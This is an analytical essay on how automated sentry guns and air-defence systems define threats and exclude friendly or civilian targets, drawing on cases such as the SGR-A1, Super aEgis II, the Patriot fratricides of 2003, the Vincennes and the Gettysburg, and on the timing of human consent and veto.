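Samsung has consistently denied that its sentry robots can fire without a human. In 2007 the company told *Popular Science* that a person had to engage a key before pressing the robot's fire button. In 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said the robots could watch automatically but "cannot automatically fire". Engadget reported that year that humans would control the guns and the robots would only alert a command centre. Boulanin and Verbruggen say each robot reportedly needed at least two people, an operator and a commander.

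Velez-Green, who collected Samsung's denials, thinks "reliable reports" contradict them. The first evidence is another remark by Myung, who said that the decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers that the robot was able to make that decision. The inference is weak, because an engineer could say the same of a robot without that ability. The other evidence is a university report for the US Office of Naval Research, the opinion of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, and articles in several major news outlets. Some of these may repeat one another or the robot's early publicity.

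Velez-Green also points out that Samsung and the South Korean government could hardly have admitted to an automatic mode, given the bad press about killer robots on the border. Their denials therefore deserve less weight, but they may still be true.

The two sides may disagree because one is describing what the SGR-A1 could do and the other is describing the version soldiers tried. A robot that finds a person, aims and waits for a signal needs only a small software change to fire without one. The SGR-A1 could probably have fired by itself if somebody had removed the human step, but the version soldiers tried probably kept that step. There is no good evidence that anyone ever used the gun without it.

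### Why customers wanted a lock on the Super aEgis II

DoDAAM, the South Korean maker of the Super aEgis II, has described an automatic mode for the gun. The company originally designed the gun to carry out the whole sequence alone, including questioning and warning the person. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, prospective buyers worried that it might make mistakes and asked for safeguards.

DoDAAM responded with three operating modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun's ability to fire and then give the command to shoot. In the second, the gun acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. In the third, nobody supervises it in real time. DoDAAM said that all its users at the time had chosen the first mode.

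The buyers' request is some of the best evidence of how far people trust such a rule. They didn't want the gun to shoot people without approval, even though they had every reason to want one that saved on guards, and they could ask the maker questions that outsiders can't.

The safeguard depends on the customer, however. DoDAAM's engineers regarded the need for human intervention as "a temporary state", according to a press report that Brehm cites. StrategyPage wrote in 2020 that, at a customer's request, the company could change most of the safety features to allow automatic fire. A buyer could therefore have the human check removed without buying a new gun, and people outside the base might not know.

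DoDAAM's gun can also reportedly detect explosives under a person's outer clothing, and the company was working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform. Both would be useful to an operator. A hidden bomb is a much better sign of intent than a human shape, but a uniform is a poor sign of what its wearer is about to do. A defecting North Korean soldier will probably be wearing a North Korean uniform, so the software would make the gun more likely to treat that soldier as an enemy.

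It is unclear where Super aEgis II guns are deployed. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen reported exports to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where the guns protected air bases and other important sites. They ruled out the demilitarized zone because of the armistice, as they did for the SGR-A1. Brehm, writing the same year, says the guns were deployed in the zone, and StrategyPage says the South Korean army bought most of them for use there. The armistice is not strong evidence against deployment, since South Korean soldiers in a guard post inside the zone tried to fire a heavy machine gun by remote control in May 2020.

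### Israel's guns along the Gaza border

Israel has used remotely operated guns on a border where many more civilians live. Its Sentry Tech system (Roeh-Yoreh, or "sees-fires", in Hebrew), made by Rafael, links sensors to machine guns in fixed positions along the edge of Gaza. According to Brehm, an operator pulls the trigger, and must first use the gun's own camera to check what the sensors have detected. One early report said the eventual aim was a "closed-loop" system with no human intervention, but Brehm found that no sentry system in use in 2017 chose and attacked targets in that way.

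The strip the guns protected resembled the Korean zone only in that people were not supposed to be there. Reports from 2007 and 2008 described plans for "automated kill zones" 1,500 metres deep. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem reported that the army had declared large areas near the fence off limits, and soldiers were allegedly allowed to shoot anyone who entered. Nobody had fenced or clearly marked these areas on the Gaza side. About 35 percent of Gaza's farmland lay within 1,500 metres of the fence.

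A farmer who entered the strip for work could meet the system's definition of a threat. Only the operator's camera check could correct this, and only if the operator's orders required more than confirming that the figure was a person. If the orders were to shoot anyone in the strip, the check just repeated the machine's test.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas began its attack by disabling many of the cameras, communications towers and remote guns along the Gaza border fence, so the operators could not see or defend much of the border. About 1,200 people died in Israel that day. Large groups of armed men breaking through a fence would meet almost any definition of a threat. The system failed because it lost the connection between the guns and the people with permission to fire them.

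A gun that switched to automatic when it lost contact would have avoided this failure, but it would also have fired at anybody near the fence that day, including Israelis running from the attackers and soldiers coming to help them. Trophy's designers appear to have made the opposite choice for unmanned vehicles. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the system shuts down if it loses contact with the remote operator, even though it shoots at rockets and not at people.

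### Misses on the Korean border

There is more public information about sentry guns on the Korean border failing to detect people than about them wrongly shooting people. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) reports that South Korea halted plans to replace some of its guards after a year-long test, ending in late 2007, in which the sensors did not reliably detect refugees or North Korean soldiers trying to cross. If this is correct, the equipment of the time could not reliably perform the first step in the sequence, finding a person, so the later steps hardly mattered.

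#### The gun that did not fire

On 3 May 2020, at 7:41 a.m., four bullets from a North Korean guard post hit a South Korean one near Cheorwon. Yang, a reporter for the newspaper Asia Economy, gives a timeline from military officials. Soldiers found three of the bullet marks at 7:51, and a battalion commander ordered them to return fire at 7:56. From 8:01 to 8:04 they tried to fire a K-6 machine gun by remote control from a protected room. They tried three times to get it working, but its firing pin had broken. They fired another machine gun at 8:13, 32 minutes after the first impact.

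StrategyPage says the weapon was a Super aEgis II and suggests that its sensors may not have detected anyone to shoot at. Yang's explanation is better because it comes from the military and identifies the broken part. Both accounts could describe the same weapon, since the K-6 and the usual gun on a Super aEgis II are both 12.7-millimetre machine guns, but only StrategyPage names the Super aEgis II.

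We can learn very little about the threat definition from this failure, because people had found the target and decided to fire, and the fault was a broken metal pin. This delayed the response by about 12 minutes, on top of the 20 minutes the soldiers and their commanders had taken before they tried to fire.

In the inquiry that followed, United Nations Command (2020), which supervises the armistice, concluded that both sides had violated it by firing, but could not determine whether the North Korean shots were deliberate or a mistake. Its investigators had more than three weeks, with full cooperation from the South but none from the North. A sentry gun that detected the same shots would have had only seconds and much less evidence. The shots would have been a far better sign of danger than a person's presence in the zone, but even they did not establish intent.

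#### Three crossings

Between 2020 and 2022, three crossings embarrassed the South Korean military. In November 2020, a North Korean man climbed the fences near the east coast without setting off the fence sensors, and soldiers found him the next morning. The military blamed a fault in the sensors.

In February 2021 another man swam south around the end of the border. South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff found that coastal cameras had recorded him several times and set off alarms, which the soldier on duty dismissed. On 1 January 2022 the man who had climbed the fences in 2020 climbed them again to return to the North. This time the cameras recorded him and an alarm sounded, but the soldiers who inspected the fence reported nothing wrong.

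Only the first of these was clearly a failure to detect someone. In the other two, the equipment worked but the guards dismissed the alarm. Their mistake was understandable, because real crossers are so rare that almost all alarms come from animals, wind or faults.

Two of the three crossings were made by people seeking a new life in the South, and the third by a man who had given up on that life. None was an attack, so the system did not miss an attacker, although it might well have missed one who came the same way. If an automatic gun had guarded those places and perfectly followed the rule that anyone who crosses is an enemy, it might have killed two unarmed men.

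### Why the lack of known shootings proves little

There appears to be no public record of a sentry gun wrongly shooting someone in automatic mode. StrategyPage wrote in 2020 that it was unclear whether a Super aEgis II had ever hit anyone in that mode, though people had entered prohibited areas around some of the exported guns.

As far as outsiders know, the guns have spent almost no time in automatic mode. We should expect no accidents from a weapon that nobody lets fire by itself, so we can't use their absence to judge the rule. The lack of accidents would be encouraging if the guns had spent years in automatic mode with harmless people walking past.

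A wrongful shooting might also be hard to recognise. When Phalanx hit the Learjet, the mistake was obvious at once because the navy had hired the aircraft. If a sentry gun killed a lost farmer in a forbidden strip at night, its log would contain the same entry as for an infiltrator, a human shape in the wrong place that ignored a warning. Unless the army found out who the person was and published the answer, the mistake would count as a success.

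### Can a rule about place stand in for status?

The law generally lets soldiers attack people because of their status, such as membership of an enemy army, or because of what they are doing. Article 36 argues in its note that no profile can capture these distinctions. Whether someone belongs to an armed group, or is taking a direct part in the fighting, requires a judgement about the particular circumstances. It says that detecting a gun would not settle the matter, even if the system also had data on the person's clothing, gestures, height and location, because a hunter or a defector might match on every point.

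Velez-Green argues that if an army can keep civilians out of an area, anyone who gets in can reasonably be presumed to be a combatant. The gun then only has to detect people, so it doesn't need a better profile of a threat. Fences around minefields also protect civilians by keeping them out. The Korean Demilitarized Zone is heavily fortified, and most North Korean refugees avoid it by travelling through China, Laos and Thailand.

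How often the presumption of a threat is right depends on who crosses the Demilitarized Zone. StrategyPage reported in 2010 that the last two North Korean incursions had been four years earlier, and that a South Korean fugitive had crossed north in 2009 to escape arrest. A North Korean soldier walked across and defected in 2015. By 2020, according to StrategyPage, most of the people South Korea detected in the zone were North Koreans trying to escape, and a warning usually persuaded them to identify themselves or turn back.

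Official figures suggest that the presumption was once much stronger. The South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) lists 1,009 North Korean infiltrations in the 1960s and 94 in the 1990s. Its totals imply 43 from 2000 to November 2020, or about two a year. These figures probably include landings by sea, so the number on foot was smaller. A guard in 1968 had good reason to assume that a person in the strip was an infiltrator, but by the time Samsung's engineers wrote that assumption into a robot, it was probably wrong more often than right.

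#### What courts have said about fences and warnings

European judges have considered several cases about killings in forbidden zones. None involved a sentry gun, but Brehm shows that the judges dealt with much the same signs a sentry gun uses.

East Germany defended its border with mines, including some that sprayed fragments when a person touched a wire. The former head of its border troops argued that high fences kept people out, signs warned them, and everyone knew the danger. But the European Court of Human Rights found in 2001 that the border regime flagrantly violated human rights. Velez-Green could fairly answer that East Germany was shooting its own citizens as they tried to leave, while South Korea faces a hostile army. The case still shows that a well-marked zone does not by itself justify killing whoever enters it.

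A Turkish case is closer to that of the lost farmer. Soldiers had mined the ground around their station for protection, fenced it, put up signs and warned the nearby village. A boy named Erkan Erol followed his sheep in and lost a leg. The court accepted that the army had not meant to endanger him, but called its precautions "clearly insufficient", partly because the mines were on the village's grazing land. On this reasoning, an army that uses a weapon unable to tell people apart has to keep harmless people out, not just warn them.

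Judgments in cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus indicate that forces may not shoot someone in a forbidden area simply because the person ignored a warning, seemed to have a weapon or wore an enemy uniform. Forces still have to judge whether lethal force is absolutely necessary against that person at that moment. One case concerned a Greek Cypriot soldier who was killed after crossing the ceasefire line to greet his Turkish counterpart.

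Brehm also argues that a robot sentry removes one of the main reasons for using deadly force while making such force easier to use. Guards may shoot to save their own lives, but when a robot takes a guard's place, no guard is there to protect. The argument is strong for a lone figure near an empty stretch of fence, but weaker if the figure is the first of an attacking force that would threaten the soldiers behind the fence and eventually Seoul.

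#### The difference that war makes

The human rights cases concern policing, and the rules are looser in battle. Brehm accepts that an army may attack people because of the category they belong to. She also accepts some use of automatic sentries around a base during active fighting, if their range and running time are short. She doubts that many borders meet this description, even between states technically still at war, such as the two Koreas.

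The laws of war also require soldiers to presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, but the rule for the Korean strip reverses that presumption. Article 36's note warns that sealing a zone shifts the burden of proof, so people inside must show that they are not targets. The SGR-A1's challenge did this literally, since the system continued to treat a person as an enemy unless they could give a password or raise both arms.

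The critics seem right that no available sensor can measure a person's status, and Velez-Green does not really dispute this. His reply shows that location can be a good substitute where the area is well sealed and attackers are common. How good the substitute needs to be depends on what the gun does next. Presence in the strip is easily enough to justify an alarm, a floodlight and a spoken warning, which do little harm to a defector or a farmer and may even help them. It is weak evidence for shooting, and an operator who can wait, talk and look again has a good chance of finding out more. The UN secretary-general and the head of the ICRC are among those who object to automatic killing however accurate it is, and *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes their joint call for a ban. Governments discussed a treaty in New York in May 2025, according to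 Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

Velez-Green would let the gun fire by itself while an operator watches and can switch it off. He concedes that the operator would be unlikely to anticipate a mistake and might not save the first innocent people the gun shot at, but says that this arrangement would prevent a massacre. That is a reasonable safeguard where crowds might approach a fence. But people who cross the Korean demilitarized zone by mistake or to defect usually come alone, so the operator would often notice the error too late to save anyone.

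## Keeping friendly and civilian aircraft out of the definition

Several methods exclude friendly and civilian aircraft that would otherwise meet a threat definition. One is a coded radio challenge, which equipment on the aircraft can answer in a fraction of a second. The best evidence on how these exclusions fail comes from longer-range air defences, which fire missiles at objects many kilometres away, because governments have investigated their mistakes more fully than those of ship guns or sentry guns.

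### The tools and their weak points

In identification friend or foe (IFF), an interrogator transmits a coded signal. A transponder on the aircraft recognises the signal and replies with a code, which the interrogator's computer must match to the right object on the radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists five modes, which can work together or alone. Mode 1 is an unencrypted code, while Mode 4 is encrypted, which makes it hard for an enemy to copy. Civil air traffic controllers also use the system to identify and track aircraft.

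Despite its name, identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment can identify only friends. It cannot distinguish an enemy from a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, because neither gives a valid reply.

A reserved flight corridor can protect friendly aircraft without requiring them to reply to an identification signal. Planners set a route, with fixed heights and speeds, for returning aircraft and tell air defence crews to expect them there. The corridor protects only pilots who keep to it, and only from crews who have the current version. An enemy who learned the route could also use it.

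A no-fire sector is a direction or block of airspace into which a weapon may not fire. Friendly aircraft inside the sector don't have to do anything to be protected, but the weapon can't fire at an attacker there either.

Air defence units can also exchange tracks (a radar's running record of each object) by radio link, so that all of them can use an identification that one has made. This fails if the link drops, or if two units confuse the numbers they have given to different objects.

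Visual identification is the last resort. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq tried to identify two helicopters by eye and by IFF, but both checks failed. The pilots mistook the US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi gunships and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard, according to The EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles*.

### Why a missing reply proves little

As with a sentry gun's password, failure to reply is weak evidence of an enemy. An aircraft's transponder may have lost power, its crew may have set it wrongly, or the interrogator may not have that day's codes. Airliners do not carry the encrypted military mode, so they never reply to interrogations in it.

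How strongly a failure to answer an identification signal suggests an enemy also depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, studied the American Patriot air defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The panel put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1.

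If one friendly aircraft in a hundred failed to reply and enemies never replied, silence would be a hundred times more common among enemies. But with 4,000 friendly aircraft for each enemy, there would be 40 silent friends for each silent enemy, so only one silent object in 41 would be hostile. Even if only one friend in a thousand failed to reply, four out of five silent objects would be friendly. The real odds were less lopsided, because a radar can usually tell an aircraft from a ballistic missile by its path.

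A silent transponder is a more useful sign of a threat when combined with another sign that friendly aircraft rarely show. Suppose one friendly flight in 100 is silent and, independently, one in 400 looks like a missile at some point. Only one flight in 40,000 would then be both silent and missile-like, but in a war of 41,000 sorties, that would still be about one aircraft.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

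On the night of 22 March 2003, the second of a pair of Royal Air Force Tornados was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. A nearby Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles aimed at ground troops. Its rules also allowed it to fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew interrogated the object, got no reply and had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

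The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the things the computer analysed. These are sensible signs, but the computer accepted a wide spread of values. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were therefore "very broad", and concluded that they should have been "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq". Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, also cited the wide criteria when reporting the findings to Parliament.

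The criteria were therefore broader than the threat required. According to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war. Nobody could have known that on the third day, but the board based its criticism of the criteria on what was already known about Iraq at the time. A profile that covers a type of missile the enemy doesn't have can cause false alarms without preventing any missed threats.

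American investigators attributed the shootdown more to the aircraft than the British board did. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that they found a transponder failure led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, and that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The British board agreed on both points but considered them only part of the cause. The British account is more convincing, because an aircraft without a working transponder is in danger only if it also resembles a threat and the rules allow the crew to fire.

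#### How each exclusion failed

Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 IFF before the engines started, and it worked. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew it had failed.

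The battery could not check Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, but they may have made no difference if the power failure disabled both modes.

The Tornado also followed the published procedures for speed and height when returning to its base. They did not account for where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach, so an aircraft could follow the procedures and still fly at a battery in a way that looked like an attack.

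Shared track data might have helped the Patriot crew identify the approaching aircraft, but the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Defense Science Board found a similar problem across American systems, which could not yet reliably exchange and match tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".

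Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. The board judged that the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to engage early and trust the system, and if the object had been a real missile, it might have killed them while they waited.

### The missile that was not there

The second Patriot accident, in early April, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest public explanation. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's study of the human side of both accidents.

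After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the computer could choose a target but not fire at it. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired.

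On its final approach, the interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the seeker found the F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board's summary implies that Patriot classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. Hawley's more detailed account, in which the computer was assessing a false object in empty sky, is probably right. If so, even a perfect transponder on the F/A-18 might not have prevented the launch, because there was nothing at the false object's position to reply. Track data from a second radar would have been a better safeguard, since interference that creates a false object on one radar is unlikely to create the same one on another.

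Hawley attributes part of the problem to logic designed for higher altitudes. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot operates in lower airspace, among many friendly aircraft. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army changed this guidance when Patriot began engaging ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. There were also anecdotal reports from that war of near misses with friendly aircraft.

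Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003, about 18 percent, were mistakes, so a crew about to fire had good reason to doubt the target. The risk to a pilot on any one flight was still small, with about one mistake for every 20,000 coalition sorties. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence itself a substantial success, counting eight of the other nine engagements as certain successes and the ninth as a probable one.

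In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that had been mistaken for an enemy missile site.

#### What changed afterwards

Britain decided to fix the Tornado's cockpit warning to show every kind of IFF failure. It also required a controller to interrogate each aircraft after take-off and confirm the reply, which would have exposed the fault while the Tornado could still turn back. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, which exercises had already shown to perform poorly, and adding safe return corridors. It also wanted operators to have more control over each engagement.

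After the second accident, the US Air Force made the most drastic change by withdrawing Patriot's authority to fire without specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied. The Army added oversight to its firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought training was still too short, and similar incidents still occurred when tests departed from the script.

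None of these public accounts establishes whether the Army narrowed the anti-radiation criteria. The British board sent its findings to the Americans and asked liaison officers to follow up, but it could not change the software.

### What the Vincennes recorded and what its crew believed

A narrower threat profile does not help if people misread the measurements. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

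The ship's Aegis system, which links radar, computers and missiles, recorded what its sensors measured. The US Navy's investigators, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could therefore compare the data with what the crew remembered.

| Sign | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily, at about 12,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending towards the ship |
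| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| IFF reply | A civil code only | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside a civil airway | Too far from the centre of the airway for an airliner |

The crew was right about other signs on its checklist. The aircraft had left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force used, it was flying towards the ship, and it did not answer warnings. But an airliner could show all of these signs, because Bandar Abbas was also a civil airport and the ship was near the airway. Height and the IFF code could have distinguished an airliner from an attacking fighter, but the crew had both wrong.

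The airliner's silence was particularly weak evidence. The ship sent most of its warnings on a military emergency frequency that the airliner could not receive. The others went out on the civil emergency frequency, but addressed an unidentified aircraft by details such as its speed, so the pilots may not have realised that they were the ones in danger.

The military code that the operator attributed to the airliner probably came from a different aircraft. Investigators thought the operator had left the interrogator aimed at Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew on, so it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor also checked the timetable of commercial flights but found no match for Flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late.

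Fogarty's team attributed the reports of a descent to stress and to people unconsciously distorting data because they expected an attack. Roberts and Dotterway (1995), in *The Vincennes Incident*, described another possible cause. Aegis had replaced the airliner's first track number with one from another American ship, and the old number had passed to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. This may explain the error better than stress alone, though both could have contributed.

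The measurements should have led the crew to doubt that they were under attack. Aegis displayed the altitude, but an operator had to request several readings and compare them to see whether the aircraft was climbing. A threat definition that depends on change over time is safer if the display shows the change directly.

### Faults of equipment, training and definition on the Gettysburg

Thirty-six years later, another Aegis cruiser mistook friendly aircraft for attackers. On 22 December 2024, the USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against Houthi drones and missiles. It fired a missile at each of two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. One missile hit its target after both crew members had ejected, and the other passed a plane length or two behind the second jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

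#### Equipment

Several systems used to exclude friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the navy's investigation, published in December 2025, describes IFF displays that showed outdated replies or did not match replies to tracks. Link 16, the radio network over which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also become unreliable. It was down for about three hours that evening, according to *Five minutes of chaos*, but came back more than two hours before the shooting.

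The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead had problems too. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF fault was partly a software problem affecting Aegis ships generally. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

#### Training and communication

The IFF fault was much more dangerous because the sailors on duty did not know about it. When an interrogator works, the lack of a reply is at least weak evidence that an aircraft is not a friend. A broken interrogator gets no reply from any aircraft, so the lack of one does not help distinguish friends from enemies.

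The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its crew had not helped plan that day's strikes on Yemen. Not every unit involved received the air defence plan. Some of the cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to too little joint training, sailors not challenging one another's mistakes, and poor cohesion in the group. This summary omits the equipment faults, so it makes the accident look more like a simple human failure than the full investigation does. The investigators still held the captain responsible and judged the decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available".

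#### Definition

The crew had labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". That label was reasonable, because without working IFF they could not confirm who was flying them. Their error was to treat "unknown" as close to "hostile". The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed probably encouraged this, because it implied that anything still in the air was an enemy.

Like a missile aimed at a carrier, a jet returning to it flies towards the ship and descends as it approaches. The published accounts do not give the criteria the crew or the computer used to identify a cruise missile, so it is unclear whether narrower criteria would have excluded the jets. But the crew had no good reason to treat a missing reply as proof that an aircraft was hostile, and a rule that kept "unknown" separate from "hostile" would have made them look for more evidence.

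### Later cases and what is known about them

The German frigate Hessen had already made a similar mistake in the Red Sea in February 2024, when it fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. The missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar system malfunctioned, according to Business Insider, so the case is as much a false alarm as the Gettysburg's. No detailed public investigation appears to explain which signs the crew relied on.

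The war with Iran that began in February 2026 has produced more losses, but the causes are mostly unknown. On 2 March, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. However, AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays reports that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired the missiles while responding to Iranian drones. CENTCOM has not publicly confirmed those reports.

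If they are right, the accident was not a failure of a ground-based system. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) points out that both types of aircraft carry IFF, and it is unclear why this did not prevent the shooting.

On 4 December, the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) counts at least four American fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in the conflict. No automated air defence has yet been shown to have misclassified any of the four.

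### Tightening the profile or requiring proof

To prevent such shootings, whoever writes the definition can tighten the profile so that fewer harmless objects match it, or require proof of hostility before anyone fires. That proof might be that a second sensor detected the object leaving an enemy launcher, or that the object had already attacked.

Tightening the profile is better where it covers weapons the enemy doesn't have. A narrower rule based on Iraq's arsenal might have saved the Tornado with little added risk to the battery. It would not have saved the F/A-18, because the false track already looked like the kind of missile Patriot was there to stop. It also would not have helped on the Vincennes, because the crew acted on the wrong height and IFF code for the airliner.

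Requiring proof protects against more kinds of error, but it takes time. When the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire without approval in 2003, ballistic missiles could arrive before approval did. Hawley writes that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The restriction did the coalition no harm because Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

In May 1987, the crew of the frigate Stark watched an Iraqi jet approach in the Persian Gulf and did not treat it as hostile, because Iraqi aircraft often flew there and had not attacked American ships. The jet's two missiles killed 37 sailors. The captain of the Vincennes knew what had happened to the Stark when his ship shot down Flight 655 less than 14 months later. A rule for declaring aircraft hostile that was strict enough to save the airliner might well have left the Stark just as exposed.

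The choice can differ by type of object. No airliner flies like a ballistic missile, so a tight profile may be enough to identify a ballistic missile if a second sensor confirms that the object exists. Cruise missiles and drones fly at heights and speeds that crewed aircraft also use, so the case for requiring proof is much stronger for them. Requiring proof will let some real attackers get closer before anyone fires, but a ship with a close-in gun has a last chance to stop them, as the Gravely did in 2024.

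## Deciding when the system may fire and who can stop it

A crew can look for better evidence before firing only if they have time and the weapon waits for them. Whether it waits depends on the operating mode (standby, advise or automatic). The mode is as much a part of the threat definition as speed or heading, because it determines what happens to an object that matches the criteria.

Suppose a friendly fighter returning to its carrier passes a ship with a Phalanx, on a course that meets all three of the gun's published tests. The gun's response depends on its mode, though the target profile stays the same. On standby, the gun does nothing. In manual mode, the console displays a recommendation to fire, which an operator who is expecting the fighter can ignore. In automatic mode, the gun opens fire once the fighter is close enough.

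### Consent and veto

| Mode | What a match leads to | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | Nothing, or a mark on a screen | The weapon stays silent |
| Advise | A recommendation to fire | The weapon stays silent |
| Automatic, supervised | Firing, unless someone stops it | The weapon fires |
| Automatic, unsupervised | Firing | The weapon fires |

In advise mode, the weapon fires only if the operator at the console consents, while in supervised automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes it. Military writers call the first arrangement a human "in the loop" and the second a human "on the loop". If the operator is asleep, busy or cut off, a weapon that needs consent won't fire at a real threat, and one subject to a veto will fire on a false alarm. The remote guns on the Gaza border needed consent, so they were useless once Hamas had cut their links in October 2023.

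A veto can only stop a shot, so it protects against false alarms, such as an airliner mistaken for a threat, but not against a missile that the software fails to identify as one.

Some weapons cannot fire until someone authorises them, while others rely on the operator to follow an instruction to get approval. The Super aEgis II sentry gun cannot fire until an operator enters a password, a safeguard its buyers requested. An Iranian air defence crew near Tehran was able to fire without approval. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, the crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's investigators reported that the crew had moved their launcher without realigning it, so the airliner seemed to be coming from a different direction. The operator was supposed to get approval from a command centre, received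 no answer and fired anyway. Iran had denied responsibility for three days, so its account deserves some caution, but if it is right, a launcher that needed a code from the command centre would not have fired at the airliner.

Crews also need to know what each mode leaves out. Automatic mode on the Cheng Kung skipped important safety steps. A Patriot battery fired by accident in 2003 partly because the battery and its launchers had separate settings.

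### How much time a person has

An object at distance *D* with speed *v* arrives after *D*/*v* seconds. The speeds and distances below are illustrative.

| Object | Speed | Distance | Time to arrive | What a person can do in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 300 m/s | 100 m | 0.3 seconds | Nothing |
| Missile, close in | 300 m/s | 2 km | 7 seconds | Press a stop button, if already alert |
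| Very fast missile | 900 m/s | 8 km | 9 seconds | Press a stop button, if already alert |
| Missile | 300 m/s | 8 km | 27 seconds | Check a screen and decide |
| Small drone | 30 m/s | 1 km | 33 seconds | Look at it through a camera |
| Attack boat | 20 m/s | 2 km | 100 seconds | Warn it by radio and watch what it does |
| Person walking | 1.4 m/s | 500 m | 6 minutes | Talk, wait and ask a commander |

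The operator gets only part of this time. The machine needs some of it to confirm that the object is real, and the weapon has to fire early enough to hit the object at a safe distance. If the system detects the object at distance *D*₁, has to open fire by distance *D*₂ and needs *m* seconds for its own calculations, the operator has

*t* = (*D*₁ − *D*₂)/*v* − *m*

A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 20 seconds to travel from 8 km away, where it is detected, to 2 km, where the gun has to fire. If the machine uses 5 of those seconds, the operator has 15 to notice the alert, find the object on the display, compare it with any friendly flights and decide. Asking the captain might take half of that time. If four missiles arrive together and one operator has to approve each shot, the operator has less than 4 seconds for each. For a single missile at 900 metres per second, the operator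 has less than 2 seconds.

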